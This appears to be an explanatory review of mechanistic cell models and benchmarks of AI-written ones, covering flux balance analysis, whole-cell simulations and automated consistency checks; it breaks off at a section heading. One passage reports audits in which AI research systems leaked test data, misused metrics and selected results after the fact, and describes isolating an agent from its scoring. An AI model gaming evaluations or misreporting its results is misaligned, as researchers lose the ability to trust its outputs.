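# Checking AI-written mechanistic models of cells that no scientist can read in full

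## Mechanistic models of cells and why no one can read them whole

A computer model of a cell is a set of equations or rules that a program uses to calculate how the cell will behave, such as how fast it grows on a given sugar or whether it survives the loss of a gene. Biologists have written such models for decades. The early ones covered a handful of reactions, but after the first complete genome sequences appeared in the mid-1990s, researchers began to assemble models with thousands.

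Many of these models are mechanistic, meaning their parts represent real components and processes, such as enzymes and reactions. A biologist can therefore remove an enzyme from the model and see what follows. A curve fitted to past growth measurements might predict next week's growth just as well, but it has no part that corresponds to an enzyme, so it can't be used this way. Including so many components and processes makes mechanistic models large, and the largest have grown well past what one person can hold in mind. AI systems have now begun to write mechanistic models too.

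### Rate equations and logic networks

A rate equation gives the speed at which the amount of one substance changes. Suppose that each minute a cell makes 10 copies of a protein and destroys a tenth of the copies it has. If P is the number of copies, then dP/dt = 10 − 0.1P. P stops changing when 0.1P equals 10, which happens at 100 copies. If the cell starts with none, P rises towards 100, quickly at first and then more slowly. The 10 and the 0.1 are parameters, and somebody has to measure or guess each of them.

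The number of parameters in a model grows faster than the number of equations. *Toward a Logic of the Organism* describes a model of three interacting proteins in the frog egg that needs thirteen constants. *Automated Conditional Screening of Multiple Escherichia coli Strains* uses a model of *E. coli* growth with 18 parameters and five equations, which cover cell mass, glucose, acetate, oxygen and the release of glucose by an enzyme. A patient reader can still keep track of every part of either model.

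Cells use signalling, a relay of molecules, to change the activity of genes in response to a hormone or to being stretched. Most of the rate constants for signalling are unknown, so modellers often use a logic-based network, which records only what activates or inhibits what. In heart muscle, the enzyme calcineurin switches on when calcium AND the protein calmodulin are both present, and it then activates NFAT, a protein that turns on genes for cell enlargement. If every activity runs from 0 to 1 and AND means multiplication, calcineurin settles at 0.5 when calcium is at 0.5 and calmodulin is at 1. A drug that blocks calcineurin sets it to 0, and NFAT loses that stimulus however much calcium there is. *Benchmarking biochemical networks generated by large language models* (Tewari, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) uses hand-built networks of this kind. One, for the fibroblasts that lay down scar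 tissue, has 91 nodes and 134 reactions, and another, for the response to mechanical stretch, has 94 nodes and 125 reactions. Software converts the diagram into differential equations without any measured rate constants, so the output is a relative activity, not a count of molecules.

### Genome-scale models and flux balance analysis

A genome-scale metabolic model (GEM) is a list of all of an organism's known metabolic reactions, linked to its genes, in a form a computer can calculate with. *Using Genome-Scale Models to Predict Biological Capabilities* (O'Brien, Monk and Palsson, 2015) lists the questions a builder must answer for every enzyme: what goes in and comes out, in what proportions, whether the reaction can run backwards, where in the cell it happens, and which gene encodes the enzyme. The standard protocol for building a GEM has 96 steps.

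A GEM manages without rate constants because of flux balance analysis (FBA), a calculation that finds reaction rates which balance every metabolite and maximise a goal, usually growth. Orth, Thiele and Palsson (2010), in *What is flux balance analysis?*, give the mathematics. A table of numbers, the matrix S, has one row for each metabolite and one column for each reaction. An entry is negative if the reaction consumes the metabolite, positive if it produces it and zero otherwise. The unknowns are the reaction rates, or fluxes, which form a list v. If the cell is in a steady state, so that no metabolite piles up or runs out, then

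S v = 0, with lower bound ≤ v ≤ upper bound for every reaction.

The model treats growth as one more reaction, which uses up building blocks in the proportions found in a cell. The computer searches the lists v that satisfy the balances and the bounds for one with the largest growth flux.

An invented cell with two metabolites and four reactions is small enough to solve by hand:

| | Uptake (v₁) | Respiration (v₂) | Fermentation (v₃) | Growth (v₄) |
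|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Energy | 0 | +4 | +1 | −4 |

Respiration needs oxygen and turns one unit of sugar into four of energy. Fermentation needs no oxygen and yields only one. A unit of growth uses up one sugar and four energy. The cell can take in at most 10 units of sugar an hour, and no flux can be negative. Reading along the rows, S v = 0 becomes

v₁ − v₂ − v₃ − v₄ = 0
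4v₂ + v₃ − 4v₄ = 0

Two equations cannot determine four unknowns, and real GEMs also have more reactions than metabolites, which is why FBA needs a goal. The energy equation gives v₄ = v₂ + v₃/4, and substituting that into the sugar equation gives v₁ = 2v₂ + 1.25v₃. A unit of growth therefore takes two units of sugar if the energy comes from respiration and five if it comes from fermentation. With 10 units of sugar, growth is highest when the cell only respires, with v₂ = 5, v₃ = 0 and growth at 5. Removing the oxygen, by setting the upper bound on v₂ to zero, changes the answer to v₃ = 8 with growth at 2. If there is only enough oxygen for v₂ = 3, the cell does both, with v₃ = 3.2 and growth at 3.8. That mixture follows from the balances and one bound, and no single line of the model prescribes it.

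The modeller also uses the bounds to simulate a knockout, a strain in which one gene has been disabled, by setting the flux of the matching reaction to zero. This cell still grows at a rate of 2 without the gene for respiration, but it cannot grow without the gene for uptake, so that gene is classed as essential in the model.

Orth and colleagues used a core model of *E. coli*, with glucose uptake capped at 18.5 millimoles per gram of dry cell mass per hour, to calculate a growth rate of 1.65 per hour with oxygen and 0.47 without. At those rates, the population doubles every 25 minutes and every 88 minutes, respectively, which agrees well with experiment. But FBA cannot predict concentrations, holds only at steady state, and in its basic form ignores regulation, such as a cell switching a gene off. In a large network, several different patterns of flux may also produce the same maximum growth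 rate, so a correct growth rate does not show which route the metabolites took.

### Whole-cell models

A whole-cell model combines metabolism, gene expression, growth and division in one simulation. *A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype* (Karr, Sanghvi and colleagues, 2012) describes the first to cover every annotated gene function of an organism, the parasitic bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium*, which has 525 genes. The model divides the cell into 28 processes and represents each with mathematics suited to it, such as flux balance analysis (FBA) for metabolism and random events for the breakdown of RNA and protein. The 28 submodels share 16 state variables, including the count of each molecule and the cell's mass and shape. For every simulated second, the program divides the shared supplies among the submodels, runs each one independently and updates the state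 variables with the results.

Suppose 100 molecules of an energy carrier are left, and the submodel for making RNA needs 90 of them while the one for making protein needs 60. Splitting the molecules in proportion to need gives them 60 and 40. Both submodels get less than they need, so the next second begins with a little less RNA and protein than they would have produced if each had run alone. The program repeats this thousands of times, until the cell divides.

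The same laboratory at Stanford then turned to *E. coli*. *Simultaneous cross-evaluation of heterogeneous E. coli datasets via mechanistic simulation* (Macklin, Ahn-Horst and colleagues, 2020) presents a model with more than 10,000 equations and 19,119 parameter values. The builders reviewed 12,000 papers for data and curated 1,200 of them by hand, according to *Multi-scale models of whole cells*. The five-equation model of the same species has 18 parameters, about a thousandth as many. Yet the large model covers only 1,214 genes, or 43% of the well-annotated ones.

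More recent work also models where molecules are in the cell. *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, 2026) simulates the full cell cycle of JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium whose genome researchers have reduced to about 500 genes, in three dimensions. The cycle lasts 105 minutes in the living cell and took four to six days to simulate on two graphics processors, according to the Center for Quantitative Cell Biology's *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026). Even in a genome this small, the functions of some genes are unknown. This is true of about 15% of the genes in JCVI-syn3.0, a close relative with 438 proteins, according to *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*.

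### Learned cell models

A learned cell model is a neural network trained to predict how cells respond to a change, without stated mechanisms. *How to build the virtual cell with artificial intelligence* (Bunne, Roohani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the programme for building these models. *Virtual cells* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the computation into three steps. An encoder turns measurements of a cell, typically the activity of thousands of genes, into a list of numbers called an embedding. A second step alters the embedding to represent a change such as the loss of a gene. A decoder turns the altered embedding back into predicted measurements.

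In the protein example above, a reader can identify the 0.1 as the rate of destruction, and a laboratory can measure it. The two-hundredth number in an embedding generally doesn't correspond to anything a laboratory could measure. Bunne and colleagues concede that learned models may not always identify mechanisms directly, and they propose using them to narrow the list of mechanisms worth testing. The term "virtual cell" doesn't distinguish learned models from mechanistic ones. People use it for learned models, but one of the early mechanistic simulation platforms was also called Virtual Cell, and Ma and colleagues use the term for both families.

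### Three meanings of "cannot inspect"

The *E. coli* model has 19,119 parameter values. At one minute each, one person would need 319 hours, or eight working weeks, to read them all before starting on the equations. A team could share the reading, but then no one would see everything. One person could approve a value that contradicts a value someone else approved, and neither would notice. Macklin and colleagues built the model partly to expose contradictions of this sort in the published data.

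Other models can be read in parts, but a biologist who follows every line may still be unable to predict what the whole cell will do. In simulations by Karr and colleagues, cell-to-cell variation was 64.3% in the time taken to begin copying DNA and 38.5% in the time spent copying it, but only 9.4% in the length of the whole cell cycle. The builders had to study the program's behavior to find out why. Cells that began copying late had meanwhile stockpiled the building blocks of DNA and so copied faster, an effect nobody had written into the program. Macklin and colleagues likewise could not tell by reading their model which parameters governed growth. They ran 20,000 short simulations, each with a random tenth of the values raised or lowered fivefold, because the parameters interact so much that they had to change many at once to see an effect. Learning what such a model does requires running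 it, which takes roughly a day on one processor core for each simulated *M. genitalium* cell, according to *Summary of the DREAM8 Parameter Estimation Challenge*.

The strongest complaint is that a model rests on concepts no person has. For example, a model might have a variable that combines the states of 300 genes and predicts cell division very well, but matches no pathway, structure or process that biology has a word for. Even if the file were public and short enough to print, a reader would not understand it. The embeddings of learned cell models are already something like this. It could happen with mechanistic models too, but it hasn't yet, since their parts still carry the names of enzymes, genes and cell types.

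The large human-written whole-cell models are thus too long for one person to read, and their overall behaviour is unpredictable. AI-written mechanistic models are, for now, easier to read. In *Morpheus.AI* (Chandratre, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), agents (language models that use tools, run code and revise their work over many steps) built models of tissues from published papers. Each model is a single file in a fixed format, which a program can check for form and a modeller can open as a diagram. Any developmental biologist can follow and dispute one agent's account of how a human embryo implants. The agent proposed that the embryo's outer cells stick to the womb lining through two named pairs of proteins, turn into invasive cells after 24 hours of contact if a certain growth factor is present, and then secrete an enzyme that digests the tissue in their way.

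Even when a model's file is small, its behaviour can be hard to predict from reading it, for AI agents as well as people. Agents using the stronger of two language models scored 0.55 out of 1 on the study's criteria when they could write model files but not run them, and 0.83 to 0.86 when they could run them. Ordinary coding errors may explain some of that gap, but it is consistent with the idea that the author of a model, human or not, has to run it to find out what it does. Each model took under two hours and cost less than four dollars, so a laboratory could afford to order a thousand, which is more than anyone would read even if each one were clear.

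### Verification, validation and refutation

Verification means checking that a model is built correctly and obeys its own rules. Suppose somebody typed +1 instead of −1 for the sugar that respiration consumes in the four-reaction cell. Respiration would then create sugar and energy out of nothing, and the cell could grow at any speed without food. A program can catch this error by closing the uptake reaction and checking whether the cell still grows. Running this check requires no knowledge of what respiration is.

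Validation means checking that a model agrees with the real organism for a stated use. The invented cell passes verification once its signs are corrected. It grows 2.5 times as fast with oxygen as without, while the *E. coli* rates given above differ by a factor of about 3.5. The model is therefore good enough for predicting whether *E. coli* grows more slowly without oxygen, but not for planning the oxygen supply of a fermentation tank.

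Refutation requires a more demanding experiment. The experimenter looks for a result that the proposed mechanism rules out, then tries to produce it. In the invented cell, energy comes only from respiration or fermentation, so a strain that lacks both cannot grow. If the real double mutant grows anyway, the mechanism is wrong or incomplete, no matter how well the growth rates matched. If the mutant dies, the mechanism has passed a test it could have failed, although a rival mechanism may also rule out growth.

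Modellers can also easily fake validation without meaning to. If a model gives a ratio of 2.5 where the data give 3.5, the modeller can get exactly 3.5 by raising the energy cost of growth from 4 to 20, or by raising the energy yield of respiration from 4 to 9⅓. Either way, the model now agrees with the oxygen data because the modeller adjusted it to. With plenty of oxygen, however, the cell burns 83% of its sugar under the first repair and 30% under the second. Measuring that share could expose a bad repair, provided the modeller had not used the measurement to choose the repair. Withheld data are measurements that modellers leave out when building a model so that they can use them to test it.

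Karr and colleagues first confirmed that their model reproduced the data they had fitted it to, such as the doubling time, and then tested it against data they had not used to build it. How much the second kind of test proves depends on the data. For example, the predicted metabolite concentrations were within a factor of ten of the measured ones for every metabolite in one compilation and for 70% in a later study, but the measurements came from *E. coli*, a different species, and a factor of ten is a wide margin.

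Hiding the scoring criteria from an agent is also a weaker test than withholding data. In the work of Chandratre and colleagues, a separate program scored the agents' models against criteria the agents never saw, but the agents had the full text of the paper whose findings those criteria describe. A high score therefore shows that an agent can turn reported behaviour into a working mechanism, but not that the mechanism would predict a measurement absent from the paper.

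## How AI systems write these models and how accurate they have been

A language model can write a mechanistic model from memory, by listing reactions it learned in training, or from a paper or a set of measurements. Tewari and colleagues tested only models written from memory. They scored each network on how closely its wiring matched that of a hand-built one and on whether it predicted the results of real experiments, and the two scores differed widely.

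### From a list of genes to a running network

The pipeline started from three signalling networks that people had built by hand from the literature, covering the enlargement of heart muscle cells, the activation of fibroblasts and the response to stretch. For each network, the researchers kept the list of genes and other components and hid the connections. A program sent the list to a language model with a prompt to identify, according to the literature, direct interactions between the first 20 entries and others on the list. Each answer had to name a source, a target and an action, either stimulation or inhibition. The program then sent the same line of praise regardless of the answers and moved on to the next 20 entries, until it reached the end of the list. Other software joined the answers into a network and converted it into a logic-based model.

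OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 each wrote each network ten times, for a total of 90. The task was easier than a human modeller's in that somebody had already chosen the components, but harder in that the generator (the AI system that writes the model) received no results from running its network.

The hand-built heart-muscle network has 106 components and contains 191 of the 106 × 106 = 11,236 possible connections. Because a network with no connections would agree with it on about 98.3% of these, Tewari and colleagues reported recall instead of overall agreement. Recall is the share of the hand-built network's reactions that the generator also listed, so a generator that listed all 11,236 connections would score 100%. Claude and GPT did list more connections than the human curators had, while Gemini's lists generally contained a much smaller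 share of reactions that the hand-built networks lack.

The researchers scored each model's behaviour by simulating experiments from the literature. For example, when heart muscle cells receive the hormone angiotensin II, they grow, make more of a hormone called ANP and make less of a calcium pump called SERCA. A model gets credit if it predicts the change observed in the laboratory.

| Network | Reactions recovered by the generators | Experiments simulated | Correct, hand-built model | Correct, AI-written models |
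|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-muscle enlargement | 38–64% | 114 | 95% | 6–33% |
| Fibroblast activation | 24–60% | 83 | 82% | 17–22% |
| Response to stretch | 29–65% | 171 | 78% | 6–15% |

On the heart-muscle experiments, the AI-written models got the equivalent of 7 to 38 out of 114 right, while the hand-built model got 108. Before running the simulations, the researchers had already helped the AI-written models a good deal by deleting every reaction that the hand-built network does not contain and by using that network's parameter values and AND rules. A list of sources, targets and actions cannot express AND rules. For example, it can state that calcium and calmodulin each stimulate calcineurin, but not that calcineurin needs both.

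Some of the extra reactions may be real interactions that the curators left out, so the researchers repeated the simulations without deleting them. The fibroblast models improved substantially, but the other two sets improved little and in some cases got worse.

### Why a network can look right and not work

A hormone at the cell surface changes the activity of a gene through a chain of reactions, and one missing link breaks the chain. Suppose a generator recovers each link independently with a probability of 0.64, near the top of the range in the table. It then recovers all the links in a three-link chain 26% of the time and in a five-link chain 11% of the time. Real networks have side routes that can carry a signal around a gap, so this calculation understates how well the generator does on long chains.

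In another way it is too favorable, because the gaps were more common in the last steps, where a signal reaches the proteins that switch particular genes on or off in a heart cell or a fibroblast. All three language models did better on the step from hormone to receptor and on relays that many kinds of cell share. The experiments measure those cell-specific genes, so a network can have most of its upstream connections right and still not connect to the outputs that decide its score.

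A model with a broken chain predicts no change, which probably explains how a score can be as low as 6%. If most of the experiments record a change, guessing "up" or "down" at random would be right about half the time, so the AI-written models must mostly have predicted no change or been wrong with remarkable consistency. The generators also listed too little inhibition in the heart-muscle network. Inhibitory connections make up 13.6% of the hand-built version but only 8.3% to 10.7% of the generated ones, and a missing inhibitor can turn a predicted fall into a predicted rise.

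Tewari and colleagues then tested the same language models on a more familiar subject, the core metabolism of *E. coli*. The hand-built reference model has 95 reactions, of which 66 belong to named genes. From the list of genes, the language models had to write those 66 reactions, giving the substances consumed and produced, their proportions and whether each reaction can run backwards. They recovered 42 to 60 of the 66 (64% to 91%). The researchers then kept the reactions that matched, added the missing non-gene reactions by hand, including the one for growth, and used flux balance analysis to test whether each resulting metabolic model could grow on each of 14 foods, such as glucose, acetate and pyruvate.

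Most of the models could not grow on any of them. A few that Gemini and Claude wrote scored close to the hand-built model.

Recall gives every reaction the same weight, even though a cell depends on some more than others. For the four-reaction cell from the previous section, a generator that recovers three of the reactions has a recall of 75%, whichever one it omits. But with plenty of oxygen, the cell grows just as well without fermentation, slowly without respiration and not at all without uptake.

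GPT's networks had a gap of this serious kind. They lacked phosphoglycerate kinase and phosphoglycerate mutase, which carry out two consecutive steps of glycolysis, the main route by which *E. coli* breaks down glucose. If no reaction consumes the substance just before the gap, the reaction that makes it must have zero flux, because the substance would otherwise accumulate. Every reaction that leads only to that substance must also have zero flux. For some models the calculation had no solution, not even one with zero growth. That can happen because the model also requires a fixed amount of energy for staying alive, and a network that cannot supply it violates the rules whatever the fluxes are.

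The recall score also did not count errors in the direction of reactions. A reaction counted as recovered if its substances and proportions matched, but the growth simulations used its direction too. A cell that lives on pyruvate has to run much of glycolysis backwards to make sugars. If a generator marks one of the necessary reactions as one-way, its model can have perfect recall and still fail to grow on pyruvate.

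The high recall for *E. coli* may reflect how much people have written about this bacterium, as Tewari and colleagues point out, and generators might do worse on a little-studied species. All four hand-built models date from 2010 to 2017, so the generators' training data may well include them or reviews describing them.

Anyone can detect the growth failures, because flux balance analysis on a model of this size takes only a moment and no one has to understand glycolysis to see that the predicted growth rate is zero. The generators in this pipeline never received the results of this analysis.

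### Agents that run what they write

Chandratre and colleagues' system, Morpheus.AI, pairs AI agents with Morpheus, an existing tissue simulator. An agent receives one scientific paper and a short prompt specifying the observations to reproduce and the time span. It writes a model file, runs it, checks the resulting images and numbers, and revises the model, working for up to four hours without human help. The prompt also forbids shortcuts, such as starting cells in the positions they are supposed to reach.

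The team tested the agent on fifteen studies, on subjects including cell migration, liver regrowth and finger formation. Ten describe a computer model that people had built in other software, so the agent had a model to copy. The other five report only experiments, so the agent had to devise a mechanism itself.

Each agent worked with one of five sets of tools, four of which let it run the simulator. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the stronger of the two language models in the study, agents scored 0.83 to 0.86 with the simulator and 0.55 without it, as mentioned earlier. The gap was wider with the smaller GPT-6 Luna, at 0.60 to 0.73 with the simulator and 0.11 without it. Giving Sol a library of 43 example models as well as the simulator made no detectable difference. A run with Luna cost $0.32 on average, less than a tenth as much as one with Sol.

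The meaning of a score of 0.85 depends on the hidden criteria, which are yes-or-no questions. Each study has between three and ten of them, typically five. For the ten papers with a published model, half the weight goes to qualitative criteria, such as whether a certain pattern appears, and half to quantitative ones, such as whether cells move at a speed within a stated range. If a study had two qualitative criteria, worth 0.25 each, and five quantitative ones, worth 0.1 each, a model that met both qualitative criteria and three of the quantitative ones would score 0.8. The score counts behaviours that the simulation reproduces, so 0.8 does not mean that 80% of the mechanism is right.

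One of the better results was a model of the *C. elegans* germ line, the tissue that produces the worm's eggs and sperm. The published model treats cells as bodies that push on one another in three-dimensional space, which Morpheus cannot simulate. The agent rebuilt the model on a grid and had to find new parameter values for it. Its counts of four types of cell came close to the published ones at every published time point it reached, from 18.5 to 35.5 hours after hatching. But the benchmark stops any simulation after an hour of computing, so this one ended at about 53 of the 87.5 hours the prompt specified, and the later part of development went untested.

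The five studies without a published model scored nearly as high as the other ten, 0.83 against 0.86. Chandratre and colleagues read this as a sign that agents formulate new mechanisms about as well as they copy old ones. That reading is generous, because these five studies provide only reported behaviour and no reference mechanism to compare with. For example, in the agent's model of human embryo implantation, the embryo crosses the womb lining after day 8. This fits laboratory embryos that had implanted by day 8 and penetrated the lining by day 10, but a model with a different pair of adhesion proteins might well have the same timing. The result does show that an agent can find a mechanism that works in simulation, whereas most of the metabolic models written from memory did not work.

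### Keeping the agent away from the scoring

Audits of AI systems that automate research have found leaked test data, misused metrics and results selected after the fact. Chandratre and colleagues designed their benchmark to make these problems hard to produce. The modelling agent works in a closed folder, where it cannot read the criteria, the scoring code or other agents' runs, and it submits only the model file. A program then runs the file again without the agent. A separate scoring agent examines the file and the new output, and gives a verdict on each criterion with its evidence. The modelling agent also rates its own attempts to decide what to revise, but those ratings do not count towards the score.

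Under this arrangement, an agent cannot report a result that its model does not produce, or show only its best figure. But the scores are only as good as the scoring agent, which is also a language model. To test the scoring agent, three of the researchers scored 225 runs by hand. The correlation between their scores and the automated ones was 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation.

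A correlation can be high even if one scorer always gives 0.2 more than the other, so the average difference matters too. The automated scores were only 0.012 higher on average. The two scorers agreed exactly in 139 of the 225 runs (62%). In the other 86, they differed by an average of about 0.15, roughly the weight of one criterion. The average disagreement over all runs was 0.059. The automated scorer is therefore reliable for comparing averages over many runs, but less reliable for judging any single model.

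The hand-scored runs came from an earlier version of the benchmark, in which GPT-5.5 wrote the models. The scorer, GPT-6 Luna, was also one of the two generators in the final study. AI judges sometimes favour answers that resemble their own. Luna may have done so here, but its models still scored well below Sol's.

### Two studies that do not measure progress

The two studies don't show that AI-written models went from at best 33% correct to about 85% within a year, because they tested the models under different conditions. Tewari and colleagues asked for a network from memory and then tested it on dozens of experiments that the generator could not consult. The agents in Morpheus.AI could read the paper and run the simulator without limit, and were judged on a handful of criteria about the behaviour that the paper describes. The language models also differ, since GPT-6.1 Sol is a full generation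 newer than GPT-5.2 Pro.

Any of these differences could account for much of the gap. Access to a simulator alone raised Sol's score by about 0.3. Sol's score of 0.55 without the simulator still isn't comparable to the result of Tewari's test, because Sol had the paper. A fair measure of progress would be to rerun Tewari's public code with a newer language model, then again with flux balance analysis added to its tools.

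### Rebuilding published models

*Benchmarking LLMs for automated systems biology model replication* (Zardo, Lauria and Tomasoni, 2026) compares generations of language models more directly, on a task that resembles the ten copying studies in Morpheus.AI. The team collected 75 articles for which experts had already written a working version of the model in a standard file format. In their system, from the Italian research centre COSBI, one agent translates the article into a model and runs it. If the run produces an error, a critique agent reviews the model and corrects it. The team tried six language models, and newer versions did better than older ones from the same company, by 4% for OpenAI and 9.3% for Google.

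Gemini 3.0 Pro, the best of the six AI systems, produced a model that ran for 97% of the 75 articles (about 73), but the model matched the published results for only 34.5% (about 26).

The standard for "accurate" was fairly lenient. A model counted as reproduced if the average fold error was below 2 on at least one simulated curve, so a model with twenty curves could fail on nineteen and still pass. The fold error at a given moment is the ratio of the larger value to the smaller, so a prediction of 10 where the expert model gives 15 is off by a factor of 1.5. The average is a geometric mean, so a curve with two points, off by factors of 1.5 and 2.5, would pass with an average of 1.94 (the square root of their product).

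The gap between 97% and 34.5% makes sense given the feedback that the critique agent receives. It gets a simulation error when a model cannot run, but a model with a wrong parameter can run without any error. In the protein example from the previous section, the number of copies settles at 100. If the article omits the rate of destruction and the generator writes 0.5 instead of the correct 0.1, the number settles at 20 and no error appears.

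Parameters are often missing from a paper's main text because authors put them in supplementary files. When Zardo and colleagues withheld those files, the average success rate over all six language models fell from 23.3% to 8.7%. Much of the failure therefore comes from missing information rather than from how well the generator writes equations, and a human modeller would also struggle without the supplement.

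### Models with a neural network inside

Some mechanistic models get their parameters from a neural network. In an epidemic model, the equations might describe how people move from susceptible to infected to recovered, while a network estimates the transmission rate for each place and week from recent case counts. The network computes the parameters θ = f_NN(D) from the data D, and the equations then compute the prediction f_mech(θ). *Are LLMs Ready for Neural-integrated Mechanistic Modeling?* (Guan, Datta and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, NIMM, that tests whether language models can write such hybrids. It covers epidemics, lung cancer treatment and the strength of metal alloys, so it provides little direct evidence about cell models, but it tests the same skill of writing equations with named parts.

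When a language model wrote the whole program in one go, 69% of the programs ran without crashing. An earlier method that repeatedly revises the whole program reached 73%. Guan and colleagues suspected that large revisions break parts that had been working, so their system, NIMMGen, changes one thing at a time and develops several versions of the program in parallel. For example, one change might add a group to a disease model for people who are infected but not yet infectious. With NIMMGen, between 84% and 99% of programs ran, and the forecasting error was as much as 95.1% lower than with earlier AI methods. The main results use GPT-4.1, an older model, so the crash rates are probably out of date.

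The forecasts are harder to interpret than the crashes. If the equations leave out an important group of people, the neural network can compensate by changing the transmission rate from week to week, and the forecast may still be good. Guan and colleagues checked that a simulated cut in contact between people lowers the peak of an epidemic, but almost any model in which infection spreads by contact would pass this test. They acknowledge that the benchmark does not test whether each step in the equations corresponds to something real.

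### Equations from text and from data

AI systems seem to write more biologically plausible equations when they read the literature before fitting the data. MEDA, a system from the University of Haifa and the Weizmann Institute of Science, has several agents that extract variables and constraints from scientific papers and then search for differential equations consistent with them. According to Ynetnews' *Newton, Meet AI*, MEDA's developers tested it on 12 systems, including predators and prey, nerve cells and chronic wounds, and it identified the relevant variables in all of them. Five mathematicians with doctorates rated the biological plausibility of the equations, and the average was about 0.97 for the full system and about 0.60 for equations that came from data alone. For chronic wounds, adding data points produced equations that fit the data perfectly but did not reflect the medical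 mechanism.

As in the wound example, *SysBio-SR* (2026), a benchmark of 198 biological systems, found that accurate curves did not guarantee the right mechanism. The plausibility ratings are weaker evidence, because equations that a system derives from the literature tend to look plausible to people who know the literature, whether or not it is right. Mathematicians also may not be the best judges of how a wound heals.

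Banerjee and Rahman (2026), in *Read Before You Fit*, avoided the need for ratings by using systems with a known answer. They generated data from four published sets of equations for inflammation and immune regulation, then tested whether an AI system could recover the equations. Their method turns a written description of the biology into formal constraints and rejects any candidate equations that break one before fitting them to the data. The constraints cut the worst error in the form of the equations from 1.397 to 0.499 with clean data and from 13.096 to 1.095 with noisy data. The reduction was larger with noisy data, as one would expect if the text supplies information that the noise has destroyed. The constraints would be useless for a mechanism that no one has described, and would exclude the right answer if textbooks describe the mechanism wrongly.

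### No whole-cell model by AI so far

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a whole-cell model written mainly by an AI system. Thornburg and colleagues, a team of 17, built the most detailed recent whole-cell model, a simulation of JCVI-syn3A. A newer *E. coli* model, described in SMS API's *v2ecoli*, combines about 55 biological processes in one simulation and builds on an earlier whole-cell model.

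AI systems have been used on several kinds of cell model, but none of those described here is a whole-cell model. In *Intelligent Tool Orchestration for Rapid Mechanistic Model Prototyping*, an agent worked in conversation with a person to build a model of whether cancer cells live or die after exposure to the signalling protein TNF. *Reconstruction of human metabolic models with large language models* presents Human2, a genome-scale model of human metabolism. The agents in *MechAInistic* analyse genome-scale models in response to plain-language questions. The coding agent in *Harnessing AI to Build Virtual Cells* writes learned cell models, not mechanistic ones.

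AI systems are still far from reliably writing an accurate model with 55 processes. If an agent wrote each process separately, and each had a 97% chance of running, the rate at which COSBI's best generator produced working files, all 55 would run at the first attempt about 19% of the time. The agent would see the errors and could try again. But if each process had only a 34.5% chance of being accurate, about 36 of the 55 would be wrong, and they would run without any error message to identify them.

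## Automatic checks on structure and conservation laws

A simulated process that runs without an error message may still break a law of physics. Mass, electric charge and energy follow the same rules in every cell, so a program can check for violations without any information about the organism, whether the model has ten reactions or ten thousand.

### Format, units and atoms

Modellers usually exchange models in the Systems Biology Markup Language (SBML), a file format with fixed places for substances, reactions, flux bounds and links to genes. Validation software lists every point where a file breaks the format's rules, such as a reaction that uses up a substance the file never defines.

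Other software checks that units match. In the protein example from the first section, dP/dt = 10 − 0.1P, the left side is in copies per minute, so both terms on the right must be too. If the file gives 0.1 as a rate per hour, the software reports a mismatch, but it doesn't detect a wrong number in the right units.

A program checks a reaction for mass and charge balance by counting the atoms and charges on each side. For example, ATP, which carries energy around the cell, releases that energy in the reaction ATP + H₂O → ADP + phosphate + H⁺. With the usual formulas, each side has 10 carbon, 14 hydrogen, 5 nitrogen, 14 oxygen and 3 phosphorus atoms and a charge of −4. If a model omits the water, the right side has two extra hydrogen atoms and one extra oxygen atom.

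Some modellers leave water out of reactions on purpose, because a cell contains so much of it that its concentration hardly changes. Shin and Hellerstein (2020), in *Isolating structural errors in reaction networks in systems biology*, therefore recommend letting users switch off atom-balance checks. They also point out that atom counts can be hard to interpret. If a modeller forgets the signalling protein MAPK, which has about 3,000 atoms, on one side of a reaction, the check lists missing carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and sulfur. Their software can instead count larger pieces, such as whole proteins and phosphate groups, and then it reports one missing MAPK.

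### Whether every substance can have a mass

Counting atoms requires a formula for every substance, and many files lack some. Gevorgyan, Poolman and Fell (2008), in *Detection of stoichiometric inconsistencies in biomolecular models*, described a class of error that a program can find without any formulas. *Integration of metabolic databases for the reconstruction of genome-scale metabolic networks* gives an example with two reactions:

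A → B
A → B + C

If mass is conserved, the first reaction requires A and B to have the same mass, m_A = m_B. The second requires m_A = m_B + m_C, so m_C must be 0. Everything in a cell has mass, so at least one of the reactions is wrong, whatever A, B and C are.

For a whole network, the program uses the matrix S from flux balance analysis (FBA). Swapping its rows and columns gives the transpose, Sᵀ. The network is stoichiometrically consistent if there is a list of masses m such that

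Sᵀ m = 0, with every mass greater than zero.

Each line of Sᵀ m = 0 is the mass balance of one reaction. The program leaves out uptake, secretion and growth because they move mass into or out of the model. It also requires every mass to be at least 1, as in the source code of MEMOTE, a widely used test suite. This requirement doesn't rule out any model that has a valid list of masses, because the whole list can be multiplied by a number large enough to bring every mass to at least 1, and the reactions still balance. The program then either finds such a list or establishes that none exists.

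Shin and Hellerstein applied the test to 826 curated models in BioModels, a public repository, and 158 of them (19%) failed. One of these had 827 reactions, but just three caused the failure, following the pattern above. Two reactions each converted one substance into another, which implied that three substances had the same mass. The third reaction combined one of those three with a fourth substance to make another of the three, which implied that the fourth had no mass. For 155 of the 158 models, their software could trace the contradiction to a small group of reactions, about four on average. A biologist can find and understand the error by reading those few reactions, without understanding the whole model.

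The four-reaction cell from the first section passed the closed-uptake check described there, but it fails this one. Its respiration turns one sugar into four units of energy, while its fermentation turns one sugar into one unit. For mass to be conserved, a sugar would have to weigh as much as four units of energy and also as much as one, which is possible only if both weigh nothing. The cell fails the check because its simplified model leaves out waste products and treats energy as a substance. Adding the waste products and writing energy as the conversion of ADP and phosphate into ATP would repair the model without changing its growth rates.

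The test can also miss a mistake that any chemist would spot. If a model's only reaction is ATP → ADP, the reaction leaves out a phosphate group, but the model still passes because nothing else in it rules out ATP and ADP having the same mass.

When a violation does affect a prediction, the error can be large. *Unveiling Metabolic Engineering Strategies by Quantitative Heterologous Pathway Design* started from a universal model that combines 108 published models and has 28,301 reactions. The model predicted 100 molecules of acetate from each molecule of glucose. Glucose has six carbon atoms and acetate has two, so each glucose can yield at most three acetates.

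### Balanced reactions in an inconsistent network

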